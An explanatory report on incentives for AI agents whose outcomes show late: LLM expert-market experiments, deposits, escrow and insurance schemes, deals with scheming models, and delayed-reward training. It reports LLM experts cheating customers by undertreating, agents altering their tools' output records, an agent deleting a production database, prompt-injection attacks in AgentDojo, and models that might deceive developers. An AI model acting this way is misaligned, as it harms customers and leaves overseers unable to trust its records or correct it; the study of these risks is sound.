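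With no rule, 80% of customers bought when they could see the objective each expert had chosen, compared with 66% when they could not. Disclosure cut the share of customers choosing self-interested models from 53% to 11% and raised the share choosing a model that maximised the total payoff from 20% to 58%. Average income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. But when every delegated model was instructed to maximise the expert's payoff, disclosure reduced the share of customers who bought from 70% to 56%, and those who stayed away avoided being cheated.

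A disclosed objective is attractive when quality shows late, because customers learn it before they pay, but someone must make sure the disclosure is true. Experts with hidden, self-interested models earned the most when there was no rule, so in an ordinary market they would have good reason to claim an objective kinder to customers than the one they used. In the experiment they could not misreport their objective, and they did not know that customers might see their choice.

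The model must also behave as its instructions suggest. In the simulations with Claude on both sides, an expert told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the big problems under verifiability. An expert told to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability. This was consistent with its instructions, because overcharging leaves the total unchanged, but a customer might have expected better.

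### GPT-5.1 over 16 rounds

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both experts and customers. They ran 50 single-round markets under each rule and objective. Liability again brought every customer into the market. With no rule, customers bought only from experts that maximised the total payoff, and those experts charged so little that they lost money.

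Under verifiability, experts with no stated objective charged about 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to undertreat, yet every customer bought. Self-interested experts charged about 5 and 9, with equal markups, and nobody bought. Customers seem to have responded to how low the prices were and ignored what the markups implied about the experts' incentives.

The researchers also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under every condition except liability, which they left out because it had already solved the problem in a single round. Experts soon cut their prices and most customers started buying. The table compares the results with no rule to those of the students who played with competition in 2011.

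| Experts | Trade, anonymous | Undertreatment, anonymous | Trade, reputation | Undertreatment, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 73% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | Nearly 100% | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 6% | 100% | 3% |

Explicit instructions to consider the customer nearly eliminated undertreatment. Models without these instructions cheated more consistently than the students did, and customers kept returning because prices were low. Experts who had any customers served about three on average, compared with about 1.5 in the student markets, so a single dishonest expert with low prices could attract most of the customers.

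The instructions for the "no objective" experts were not quite neutral, however. They included a reminder that these experts had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem, and a direction to find a strategy for the game. A model advising a real customer might behave differently without that prompting.

Reputation had no consistent effect on fraud. When no rule applied, it left undertreatment by self-interested models at 100% and reduced it somewhat for models given no objective. Among models told to be fair, it increased overtreatment by about 22 percentage points.

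Reputation's effect on income is harder to judge. Erlei and Meub report that, with no rule, reputation reduced total income in markets with self-interested experts from about 15 to 9.75 a round. When experts had no stated objective, it raised income from about 15 to 20. But if half of all problems are big and experts undertreat every big one, four customers and their experts can together earn at most 12 a round. With 87% undertreatment, the limit is still below 14. Big problems may therefore have been rarer in some conditions, and the differences in income could have little to do with reputation.

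Kind instructions also cost the experts money. With no rule, experts told to maximise the total payoff lost about 1 a round, so an owner who cared only about profit would not use such a model unless somebody compensated him. Verifiability helped a little, because experts told to be fair then earned more than those with any other objective.

The Claude and GPT studies each used a single model, the first from October 2024 and the second from November 2025. Customers in the two studies differed in when they would buy, and newer models may behave differently from both.

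### If the outcome came five years later

In all these markets, the experimenters enforced liability by removing the option to undertreat. A real expert still has that option, so the stake condition applies to her. Undertreating a big problem saves her 4. If she must pay the customer 10 for an unsolved problem, she will treat him properly as long as he has at least a 40% chance of proving his case and collecting.

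With the roofer's five-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the necessary chance rises to 64%. If there is also a 30% chance that she has gone out of business by then, the customer must be able to prove his case 92% of the time. The laboratory results support making experts responsible for outcomes, but they do not show that a late and uncertain penalty would bring customers back to the market.

For the same reason, the experiments do not show that liability is better than verifiability when outcomes come late. They compared a perfect record of the treatment with a perfect guarantee of the result. A roofer's photographs of the flashing are available on the day of payment, but his liability for a leak may be worth little by year four. The photographs would be particularly useful to an owner who could show them to a surveyor and find out whether the work was adequate. Customers in the game could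 see only which treatment they had received, and had no one to tell them whether it was the right one.

Learning outcomes late would probably weaken reputation further, as it does for roofers. Customers in the 16-round games learned after each round whether the treatment had worked. If they had learned five rounds later, an expert could have cheated in each of the last six rounds, instead of only the last one, without losing any sales.

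## Guarantees, deposits and insurance for AI agents sold as a service

A company that sells the work of an AI agent decides, within the law, how much it will owe if the work is bad. An agent here is software that carries out a task on its own, for example by running code, sending messages or moving money.

Suppose a firm sells an agent that prepares companies' tax returns for 400 each. Having a return properly checked costs the firm 60 and lowers the chance of a serious error from 3% to 1%. An error costs the customer 10,000 in penalties, and the tax authority takes about three years to find it.

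The check prevents 200 of harm on average, so both sides should want it. By the stake condition, the firm must stand to lose at least 60 / 0.02 = 3,000 per error, even if customers can trace every error to it. That is seven and a half times the fee, whereas the roofer's stake was a quarter of the price of the roof. Agents often work for small fees with access to valuable things, so the fee alone is rarely a large enough stake.

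### Who pays for an agent's mistake

An AI agent owns nothing, so a deposit "posted by the agent" is its owner's money. The loss from an agent's mistake can fall on the customer, the firm that deploys the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or an insurer. The developer can make the model more reliable, while the deploying firm chooses the agent's tasks and permissions and how carefully anyone checks its work. Ideally, the developer and the firm would each lose money when their own part goes wrong.

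Under their standard contracts, developers risk little of their own money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the tax firm used the same cap, a customer who buys one return a year could recover at most 400. Skipping the check would then save the firm 60 and add 8 to its expected losses.

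Some customers get more than the contract requires. After Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund. But customers can't easily count on a refund that depends on goodwill.

Some sellers charge only for results, for example by taking a fee for each customer query the agent resolves. The seller risks that fee only until someone counts the query as resolved. A person who receives plausible but wrong tax advice may leave satisfied, and the seller gets paid. Even if the tax firm refunded its fee three years later for every faulty return, it would lose no more than it does under the cap.

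### One job in escrow

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing the money in a job done by an agent. In its example, a customer called Andy wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. He offers a 50-cent fee, the seller asks for $2, and both sign the final terms. Andy's $2 fee goes into escrow.

Escrow protects only the fee, but the agent also needs Andy's $10 before anyone can check the result. An underwriter, who covers losses in return for a premium, therefore offers to insure the $10 for 20 cents if the seller deposits $1. Once Andy pays the premium and the seller makes the deposit, the agent receives the $10, exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt.

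An evaluator compares the receipt with the signed terms. If they match, the seller collects the $2 and gets its deposit back. If they don't, Andy gets his fee back and the seller may forfeit its deposit. If the insurance covers the failure, the underwriter also pays Andy's loss up to an agreed limit. If Andy declines the insurance or the seller refuses to make a deposit, the job can go ahead only if Andy explicitly accepts the risk.

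ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain, uses the same basic sequence. A client funds a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator either accepts it, which releases the money to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the money to the client (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, *Tempting the Agent*, 2026).

A bank receipt is good evidence about a currency exchange. An evaluator of a tax return can confirm that the agent filed it on time and that the sums add up, but cannot know how the tax authority will treat it three years later. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the parties can agree on how long the customer has to make a claim, so they could lock up the tax firm's deposit for three years. At the roofer's interest rates (10% on borrowing, 4% on the deposit), the firm would have to deposit about 3,550 for losing it after three years to matter as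 much as losing 3,000 today. Waiting three years to get it back would cost the firm about 550, more than the whole fee.

The evaluator could instead prepare the return again from the customer's documents and compare the two versions. This could reveal many errors before any penalty, because the mistakes are already in the return. But it works only if the evaluator notices what the agent missed.

### Deposits that depend on the agent's record

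Software can keep a fuller record of its work than a roofer can. Cheng Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a deposit scheme around such records. A provider writes a promise as a rule a computer can check, for example that an assistant will email only people on a given list. The provider then backs the promise with money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically.

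While the agent works, the system records its actions and sends the customer signed codes that would reveal any later change to the record. A customer who thinks the agent broke the promise posts a bond and files a challenge. The provider then has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, or it loses the case. If the record shows a violation, the customer receives the promised sum; otherwise, the provider keeps the customer's bond.

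The signed codes are included because the provider has a reason to alter the record and the agent may be able to. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on an attack by OpenAI agents on the software platform Hugging Face. According to Hua and colleagues, METR found that agents had altered their tools' output in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

The verifier judges the conduct, as a court does in a malpractice case, so the customer can win a claim before any harm appears. The tax firm could promise that its agent will never file a return without a qualified person's approval. The verifier could check for that approval on the day of filing, but the record would not show whether the person had read the return.

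In tests on three sets of benchmark tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed some of the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. The system also reported violations in about 7% of the runs that had none.

These averages combine very different results across benchmarks. More than half of the violations came from AgentDojo, where attackers try to trick an agent into a specific harmful act. The researchers could write rules against those acts, such as sending a particular phishing link, and the system caught over 90% of the successful attacks. In the other two benchmarks, which cover customer service and office work, it caught only 18% of violating runs with the original software and 59% with the improved version. The labels came mainly from a vote among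 three language models, and the vote agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 runs.

False alarms matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose the tax firm's agent breaks a promise on 1% of returns with the check and 3% without it. Suppose also that the verifier performs as well as the improved system did on those two benchmarks, with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If customers file every claim they would win, the firm must lose about 5,600 per claim for the check to be worthwhile. A firm that runs the check would then expect to lose about 350 of its 400 fee on each return, nearly all of it to false alarms.

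*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a deposit for damage that the parties can measure and limit in advance. If an agent deletes too much from a database, for example, the operator first restores a backup, and the deposit pays for any remaining damage. The scheme excludes leaked data, irreversible payments and reputational damage, because nobody can put a credible limit on those losses beforehand.

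In a simulated database environment, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow run by a single company performed just as well. The blockchain therefore did not improve compensation, though it would protect customers from an escrow company that refused to pay.

### One reserve for many customers

A provider can save money by using one reserve to back many jobs. If the tax firm files 1,000 returns a year and errors take three years to appear, 3,000 returns are open to claims at any time. A separate deposit of 3,550 for each return would tie up more than 10 million. With careful work, only about 30 of those returns should contain an error. If the errors are independent, a reserve of about 180,000, enough for 50 payouts, would almost certainly cover them.

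But every return comes from the same model. If the model misapplies a new tax rule, it may make the same mistake in all of them, and the reserve will compensate only 50 of the 3,000 customers. After that, the firm has no reserve left to lose, however many other returns are wrong.

A dishonest provider can also empty a shared reserve. Cheng Hua and colleagues point out that a provider who knows how to make its agent break a promise could pose as a customer, trigger the failure and claim the reserve before genuine customers do. They note that the provider would lose its reputation, because everyone could see that the reserve was empty.

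### Reputation that an owner can abandon

A provider has little to fear from a bad reputation if it can start again under another name. Gatta and colleagues add that a good reputation makes cheating more tempting, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a better record.

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 of customers' money each month for a 2% fee, and its owner could steal 80,000 of it. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, the fees are worth about 250,000 today, so he won't steal if the theft would end the business. But if he can set up a new agent for 5,000 and win back the same business within a year, the theft costs him only about 23,000 in lost fees plus the 5,000, far less than the 80,000 he takes. Without a deposit, he would be deterred only if rebuilding the business took nearly four years.

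A deposit of about 55,000 that the owner forfeits if he steals would also deter him. At the tax firm's interest rates, tying up that money costs about 3,300 a year, or 14% of his fees. The deposit must grow with the business, because a more trusted agent handles more money. Gatta and colleagues warn that a larger deposit makes honest business less profitable and may reduce the effort an honest owner puts into quality.

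The model can describe any market in which sellers can replace their identities. Ethereum is the example because an agent's public record there doesn't have to be linked to a known person or company. Another Ethereum proposal, ERC-8004, lets customers attach feedback to an agent's identity, but it doesn't stop the owner from creating another identity.

Theft is usually obvious soon afterwards, but the tax firm could collect three years of good ratings before the agent's first error came to light, then drop the agent's name. It could also keep the name and replace the model behind it, leaving customers to rely on ratings earned by a different model.

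### Why insurers are cautious

An insurer can pay a customer even if the seller has gone out of business. As with malpractice insurance, this coverage protects the customer but doesn't make the seller more careful unless the insurer checks the work or charges careless sellers more.

Wenyue Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs under the Agentic Risk Standard, in which customers could choose whether to buy insurance. When the insurer charged only its expected losses, customers insured 45% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%, but the insurer went into debt. When it charged twice as much, customers insured only 13% of jobs and their average losses fell by 24%. Charging 10% more than expected losses was enough to keep the insurer solvent.

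Customers seemed best protected when the insurer overlooked risky jobs and charged too little. Their losses then fell by up to 91%, but in the worst case the insurer ended more than 67,000 in debt. The simulation let it keep paying claims, which a real insurer could not do. The researchers did not base the failure rates on real agents. They also assumed that everyone learns the true outcome when the job ends, whereas the tax firm's insurer would have to set premiums for three years before it saw the first claims.

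In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue that AI agents change too quickly for insurers to rely on past losses, because those claims would describe an older model. They recommend testing each agent before insuring it and monitoring it afterwards. They also warn that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault could produce claims from many customers at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market.

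Insurers can also base the premium on what the agent does and whose assets it can damage. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried this on an artificial set of customers and reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per job. They set the losses using their own rules, so a price based on the same information was likely to do well. They also used 1,000 real records of coding agents to decide when somebody should step in before a risky action, which reduced the average of the worst 5% of estimated losses by 72%. Neither test used actual losses, because insurers do not yet have a history of real claims to test against.

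According to Trout and colleagues, most insurance for agents' mistakes is currently "silent", meaning that older policies cover the loss because nobody thought to exclude it. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude claims related to generative AI. Bauer (2026) reports in *Three Ceilings* that by spring several large insurers, including Chubb and Travelers, had filed to use these clauses or their own versions, though each insurer can decide which policies to attach them to. Dedicated AI insurance is also available, including from Munich Re and at Lloyd's of London, typically with limits of about $10 million to $25 million.

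### Bauer's three limits on a guarantee

Bauer asks when a seller of expert work can use a guarantee to show that it is competent. In his model, the guarantee must be large enough to compensate the customer on average, even though some customers will fail to prove their case. It must also be small enough for a court to enforce, and for the seller to pay. If *v* is the customer's loss and *q* the chance of proving a failure, a suitable guarantee exists only if

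***v* / *q* ≤ the smaller of what the law will enforce and what the seller can pay.**

Suppose the tax firm's customers can prove 85% of errors. The guarantee must then be at least 10,000 / 0.85, or about 11,800. Courts may refuse to enforce agreed damages that are far out of proportion to the harm. If the law allows up to twice the loss, the firm can promise at most 20,000, provided it has the money. That is enough as long as customers can prove at least half of the errors.

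AI can reduce that chance if the customer uses one model to check another. Call the share of errors that are common to both models *k*, and the chance that the checking model misses a common error *s*. Customers can then prove 0.85 × (1 − *k* × *s*) of the errors, and this is at least half if

*k* × *s* ≤ 1 − 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.41.

Bauer sets *k* at 60%. If the checking model misses half of the common errors, customers can prove about 60% of all errors, and a guarantee of 16,800 is enough. If it misses all of them, customers can prove only 34%, and the guarantee would have to be 29,400, which is more than the law allows.

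The 60% figure comes from a study of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Bauer acknowledges that this is only a rough guide and that about a third of such answers would match by chance. Removing those matches lowers the figure to about 40%, at which a guarantee of about 19,600 is possible even if the checking model misses every shared error. The conclusion depends heavily on a number nobody has measured well. Bauer expects that number to rise as models improve, because he thinks they lose their individual errors faster than their shared ones.

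If the checking model cannot detect a type of error, improving it in other ways does not help. A useful check must fail for different reasons from the work it checks, as when someone compares a tax return with bank statements. The tax authority is slow, but its audit doesn't share the seller's blind spots unless it relies on the same model.

The law usually limits the guarantee on a small contract, and the seller's assets usually limit it on a large one. If a seller can pay 5 million and the law enforces guarantees of up to twice the loss, the seller's assets become the limit for contracts worth more than 2.5 million. Bauer estimates that American courts enforce about the amount of the loss, English courts around three times that amount, and German courts around ten times in negotiated contracts between businesses. By his test, no guarantee works in the United States unless customers can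 prove every failure.

That test is too strict for a customer who mainly wants the seller to be careful. If customers can prove half of the errors, the tax firm needs to lose only 6,000 per proven error to make the check worthwhile, or about 8,000 allowing for the three-year delay. A guarantee of 10,000 would be enough, even under Bauer's reading of American law. He insists on full compensation partly because he assumes that the customer cannot affect the chance of failure, but a customer can raise it by giving the tax agent the wrong invoices.

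Bauer estimates the effect of the insurance exclusions for six kinds of work in four countries. Without cover for AI, the seller's assets become the tighter limit in 11 of the 24 combinations, up from 3. If the checking model misses 40% of common errors, the number of combinations in which a guarantee works falls from 12 to 4. These estimates assume that a seller's own capital is 15% of its former insurance limit. At 25%, guarantees would still work in 10 combinations. The standard American clauses apply to general liability insurance, but the firms in his model rely on professional indemnity insurance. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broad AI exclusion for professional policies, but that alone does not mean most firms have lost their cover.

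Bauer's study is a single-author working paper, and he chose many of its values by judgment. He founded and runs a compliance advisory firm, which he discloses as an interest. The formula is useful for seeing which limit matters, but the counts are only illustrations.

### European liability for defective software

A seller can owe money for defective software even without a guarantee. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and Bauer notes that it extends strict liability to software. An injured person must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless.

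The directive gives people three years to sue from when they discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, which could matter for software that its maker keeps changing.

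These time limits would not help the tax firm's customers, because the directive covers individuals' injuries and damage to their private property or data, not companies' financial penalties. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, so claims outside the directive depend mainly on contracts and national law.

### Promising to pay the AI system itself

A few researchers have asked whether the AI system itself could have something to gain or lose. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers a model whose goals conflict with its developer's but which is not yet capable enough to be confident of getting its way. The developer could promise that if the model reveals its goals or works honestly now, it will later receive something it wants. Like an employer who defers a bonus, the developer could wait to deliver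 the reward until it had better evidence of whether the model kept its side of the deal.

The promise is useful only if the model wants something the developer can provide later. A model that cares only about its score on the current task would have no reason to accept, and neither would a model that cares only about its continued operation and expects the developer to delete it before payment. The offer would work better on a model that wants some lasting change in the world, such as more money for a particular cause, and would accept a modest amount.

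The model must also think the deal is better than its alternatives. Suppose it sees a 2% chance of getting everything it wants by deceiving people, and values that outcome at 100. If it thinks the developer has a 10% chance of keeping its promise, the payment must be worth at least 20 to it. At 80%, a payment worth 2.5 would be enough, so a developer with a reputation for keeping its word could offer much less.

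Models have good reasons to doubt an offer of payment. Developers often test them with invented situations, and the offer could be another test. A model cannot ordinarily sue for payment, and the people who made the promise may have left the company before the payment is due. An independent foundation could hold the money, which would help if the developer later went bankrupt or changed its mind. But the developer controls much of what the model reads, so the model may not be able to confirm that the foundation exists.

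*Being honest with AIs* (Finnveden, 2025) argues that developers should adopt a policy of honesty towards their models so that such promises become believable. Developers might have to give up some tests that depend on deception, or agree on a way of marking statements that they will never fake. Even then, they would have to guard against models that pretend to have hostile goals to be paid for giving them up.

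## Rewarding a model once the outcome is known

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without promising it anything, by training it on the results of its work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and a program or a person gives the results a score, called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who falls, adjusts and tries again without anyone naming the right angle for the handlebars. A delayed reward is one that the developer can compute only when the real outcome of the model's action is known.

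Language models are often trained by attempting the same task several times. The training procedure compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

### How a reward differs from a wage

Suppose the tax firm trains its agent by subtracting reward for every return in which the tax authority later finds an error. This works differently from a bonus that the firm pays only if the authority finds no error, although the two look similar.

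A deferred bonus makes a roofer careful from his first roof, because he thinks about the money he could lose. A delayed reward for a tax return that an agent filed three years ago can improve only later returns, by changing the model that prepares them. This works even if the model has no information about the penalty and no motive to avoid it. The model has a stake only during training, because after training ends, further errors no longer change it.

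The roofer also wanted extra money for waiting, which was the reason not to postpone his bonus until all the evidence was in. A model does not spend its reward and so gains nothing from receiving it sooner, which means the developer need not increase the reward to make up for a delay.

Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which resembles impatience. In the standard formulation, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) set out in *PEBBLE*, training maximises a sum of rewards in which a reward *k* steps ahead counts γ^*k* as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much. But the developer chooses γ, and it applies to steps within a task, not to the days that pass before the outcome is known. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), developers who train language agents on a reward at the end of the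 task typically set γ to 1, which removes the discount.

A model's penalty is not limited by what it can pay. A roofer who has only 3,000 cannot pay a penalty of 5,000, but a developer can subtract any amount from a model's reward. The model also cannot turn down the job, so the developer does not have to compensate it for the risk of being penalized for bad luck.

The stake condition still applies, in units of reward. Suppose the developer also wants quick work and subtracts 0.01 whenever the agent spends time on a proper check. The check lowers the chance of an error from 3% to 1%, so the penalty for an error must be at least 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. If the tax authority finds only half of the errors, the minimum penalty doubles to 1. If the developer subtracts nothing for checking, any penalty for errors gives the agent a reason to check.

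Luck still causes trouble, but the developer can deal with it by collecting more data. The roofer's care cut the risk of a leak from 45% to 5%, and about eight careful roofs and eight careless ones would make that gap twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance. The tax firm would need about 390 checked returns and 390 unchecked ones. Larger penalties would not reduce that number, because they magnify the noise as much as the signal.

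### What waiting costs

Even without impatience, waiting until there is nothing more to learn has drawbacks, most obviously that it slows the developer's learning. If each round of results takes three years, ten successive rounds of training take thirty, even if every round covers a million returns. The firm can start new batches in the meantime, but only without the lessons of the earlier ones.

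The results also describe an old version of the model, and they become less useful the more the present version differs from it. Suppose the old version skipped the check on half of its returns and the present one skips it on 5%. The old records then overrepresent that mistake. A training procedure can allow for this by weighting each old action by the chance that the present version would take it, divided by the chance that the old version did. An unchecked return would get a weight of 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1.

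By the time an outcome arrives, the developer may have replaced the model. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines many measures of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, so the tax firm's three years would span more than twenty leads of that length. Models remain in use after they lose the lead, so this comparison overstates how quickly they are replaced, but few developers would still be training a three-year-old model.

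A developer has an advantage over an employer here because it can train a new model on the old one's record. Docking a roofer's pay for his predecessor's leaks would be unfair and usually illegal. The old model's record will be useful to the extent that the new model would otherwise make the same mistakes.

Online advertisers already face a mild form of this problem, as Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*. Platforms want to predict which clicks on an advertisement will lead to a purchase, but people may buy hours or weeks after clicking. Platforms usually wait for a fixed period and count any click that hasn't led to a purchase by then as a failure. Waiting longer makes these labels more accurate but leaves the model more out of date.

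### Escrow: storing the action until the reward arrives

The training equivalent of escrow is to store a record of what the model did, wait for the outcome, then compute the reward and update the model. Storing the record costs little and nobody has to borrow in the meantime, whereas the roofer's five-year escrow cost him about 1,600.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for forecasts. Every day it collects candidate events from 72 websites, turns them into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and keeps 500 spread across different subjects. A typical question is whether tomorrow's highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 20:00 the model searches the web at least once and gives a probability for each event, making four attempts per question. The system stores the searches, the reasoning and the forecast. At 20:30 the next day it looks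 up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models in this way for eight days, saving a copy of each model every day. They then tested all the copies on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the models' stated probabilities came closer to how often events happened. The models also did better on questions with several options or a numerical answer, although the training used only yes-or-no questions.

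The experiment shows that the delayed loop works, at least when the delay is one day. No model in the comparison trained for eight days on questions with known answers, so the experiment does not show that training on fresh outcomes works better than training on old ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the models could also look up betting odds on sites such as Polymarket, so some of the improvement may come from getting better at finding other people's forecasts.

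An escrow contract must specify what happens to the money if nobody reports on the roof. In FutureWorld, on average 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the appointed time, and the system discarded them after one attempt. Some of the answers would have appeared a day or two later. Discarding these questions wastes data and may bias training if late or postponed events differ from punctual ones. The advertisers' rule of treating a missing outcome as a failure is more obviously biased, since it labels every late purchase as no purchase. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

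### A stated probability as a warranty

A roofer who offers a warranty is claiming that his work is good, and he pays more if the claim is false. A model can make a similar claim by stating the probability that something will happen, and the developer can score it when the outcome is known. FutureWorld uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the Brier score.

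Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%. A model that claims 90% can expect a score of

0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33.

If the true chance is 60% and the model claims 60%, its expected score is 0.24. In general, if the true chance is *q* and the model claims *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The model cannot reduce the first term by changing its claim, because that term is due to luck. The second term is the penalty for a false claim, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*.

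Training can still reward exaggeration on a single event. The table gives an example in which a model makes four forecasts of the same event and the training procedure compares each forecast's reward with the average of the four.

| Forecast | Reward above average if the event happens | Reward above average if it does not | Mean, if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.123 | +0.228 | +0.018 |
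| 60% | −0.033 | +0.118 | +0.028 |
| 70% | +0.038 | −0.013 | +0.018 |
| 90% | +0.118 | −0.333 | −0.063 |

If the event happens, training makes the most confident forecast more likely and the accurate one slightly less likely. Accurate forecasts score better only over many events, and the advantage of saying 60% rather than 70% when the true chance is 60% is small. A developer who can score only a few outcomes a year would have trouble teaching a model to prefer the accurate forecast.

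In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided the wait by using events that had already happened. They generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and let the model see only articles published before the date of each forecast. All the events took place after the model's original training data ended, so it could not have learned the answers from that data. A second language model with access to later news determined what had happened.

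Turtel and colleagues rewarded the model with the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. This penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. If the true chance is 60%, forecasting 99% instead of 90% raises the expected Brier score from 0.33 to 0.39 but nearly doubles the expected logarithmic loss, from 0.98 to 1.85. They kept all forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limited the loss on any one forecast to about 6.9.

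Qwen3-32B, an open model, was trained and then tested on questions about later events. Of these, 500 were generated in the same way as before, and 293 were written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
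|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The trained model beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. The improvement is large, but the original model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts helped a little on the Metaculus questions and made the Brier score slightly worse on the others. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, so an independent test would be welcome.

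A tax agent could make the same kind of claim about its own work, for example that a return has a 4% chance of containing an error, and the firm could then send the riskiest returns to a person. But a scored forecast only gives the seller a way to advertise good work, while a warranty also gives it a reason to do better work. A careful roofer who honestly forecasts a 5% chance of a leak has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, which is worse than the perfect score of 0 that a roofer gets by leaving a hole in the roof and forecasting a certain leak. If the model can affect the outcome, the developer must therefore reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts.

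### Clawback: changing a reward after the update

Some faults come to light only after the developer has used the reward to train the model. An employer who discovers a fault late can claw back the bonus, and full repayment undoes the payment, but a developer who subtracts the same reward does not get the earlier model back.

An agent might skip the check on half of the tax returns it prepares. A customer is pleased with one unchecked return, so training gives skipping the check a reward of 1. In a simple model with one parameter θ, the chance of skipping is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and each update adds 2 × reward × (1 − *p*) to θ. The reward raises θ from 0 to 1 and the chance of skipping from 50% to 73%. Three years later, the tax authority finds an error, and the developer gives the same action a reward of −1. Because *p* is now higher, the second update is about half as large as the first,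 and the chance of skipping falls to 61%.

A real model changes much more in three years. The first reward made the agent skip more checks, which earned it further rewards. Later training also built on the altered model. Subtracting one reward leaves all of this in place. To undo it exactly, the developer would have to restore a copy of the model from before the mistake and repeat all the later training with the right rewards. A less demanding remedy is to keep penalising unchecked returns until the agent stops skipping the check, without trying to reconstruct the model that would have existed otherwise.

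Researchers have published several methods for revising past rewards or labels, though none is quite a clawback. The closest is PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues, which trains simulated robots from people's judgments about which of two short clips shows better behaviour. A separate reward model learns from these judgments and scores everything the robot does. Whenever new judgments change the reward model, the system re-scores all of the robot's stored experience and continues learning from it. This is possible because the training method learns from old actions as well as new ones. If people notice that the robot has found an unwanted way to score highly, they can correct the scores of its past actions, but the corrected scores affect only later updates.

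*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) deals with rewards that arrive in two stages. A fast, unreliable judge scores an answer at once, and a slower, better one scores it after the model has been updated. The method adds the difference between the two scores to the next update, adjusted for how much the model has changed, and leaves earlier updates unchanged. Raj compared it with the alternatives on a toy problem with three situations and two actions, where the slow scores arrived an average of 25 updates late.

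| Method | Remaining error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the late score | 0.045 | 1 |
| Wait for the late score before each update | 0.0017 | 26 |
| Correct the next update | 0.0009 | 1 |

Correcting was as fast as ignoring the late score, but the uncertainty is too large to say that correcting was also more accurate than waiting. Raj checked parts of the calculation on scores from larger language models but has not yet trained such a model with the method.

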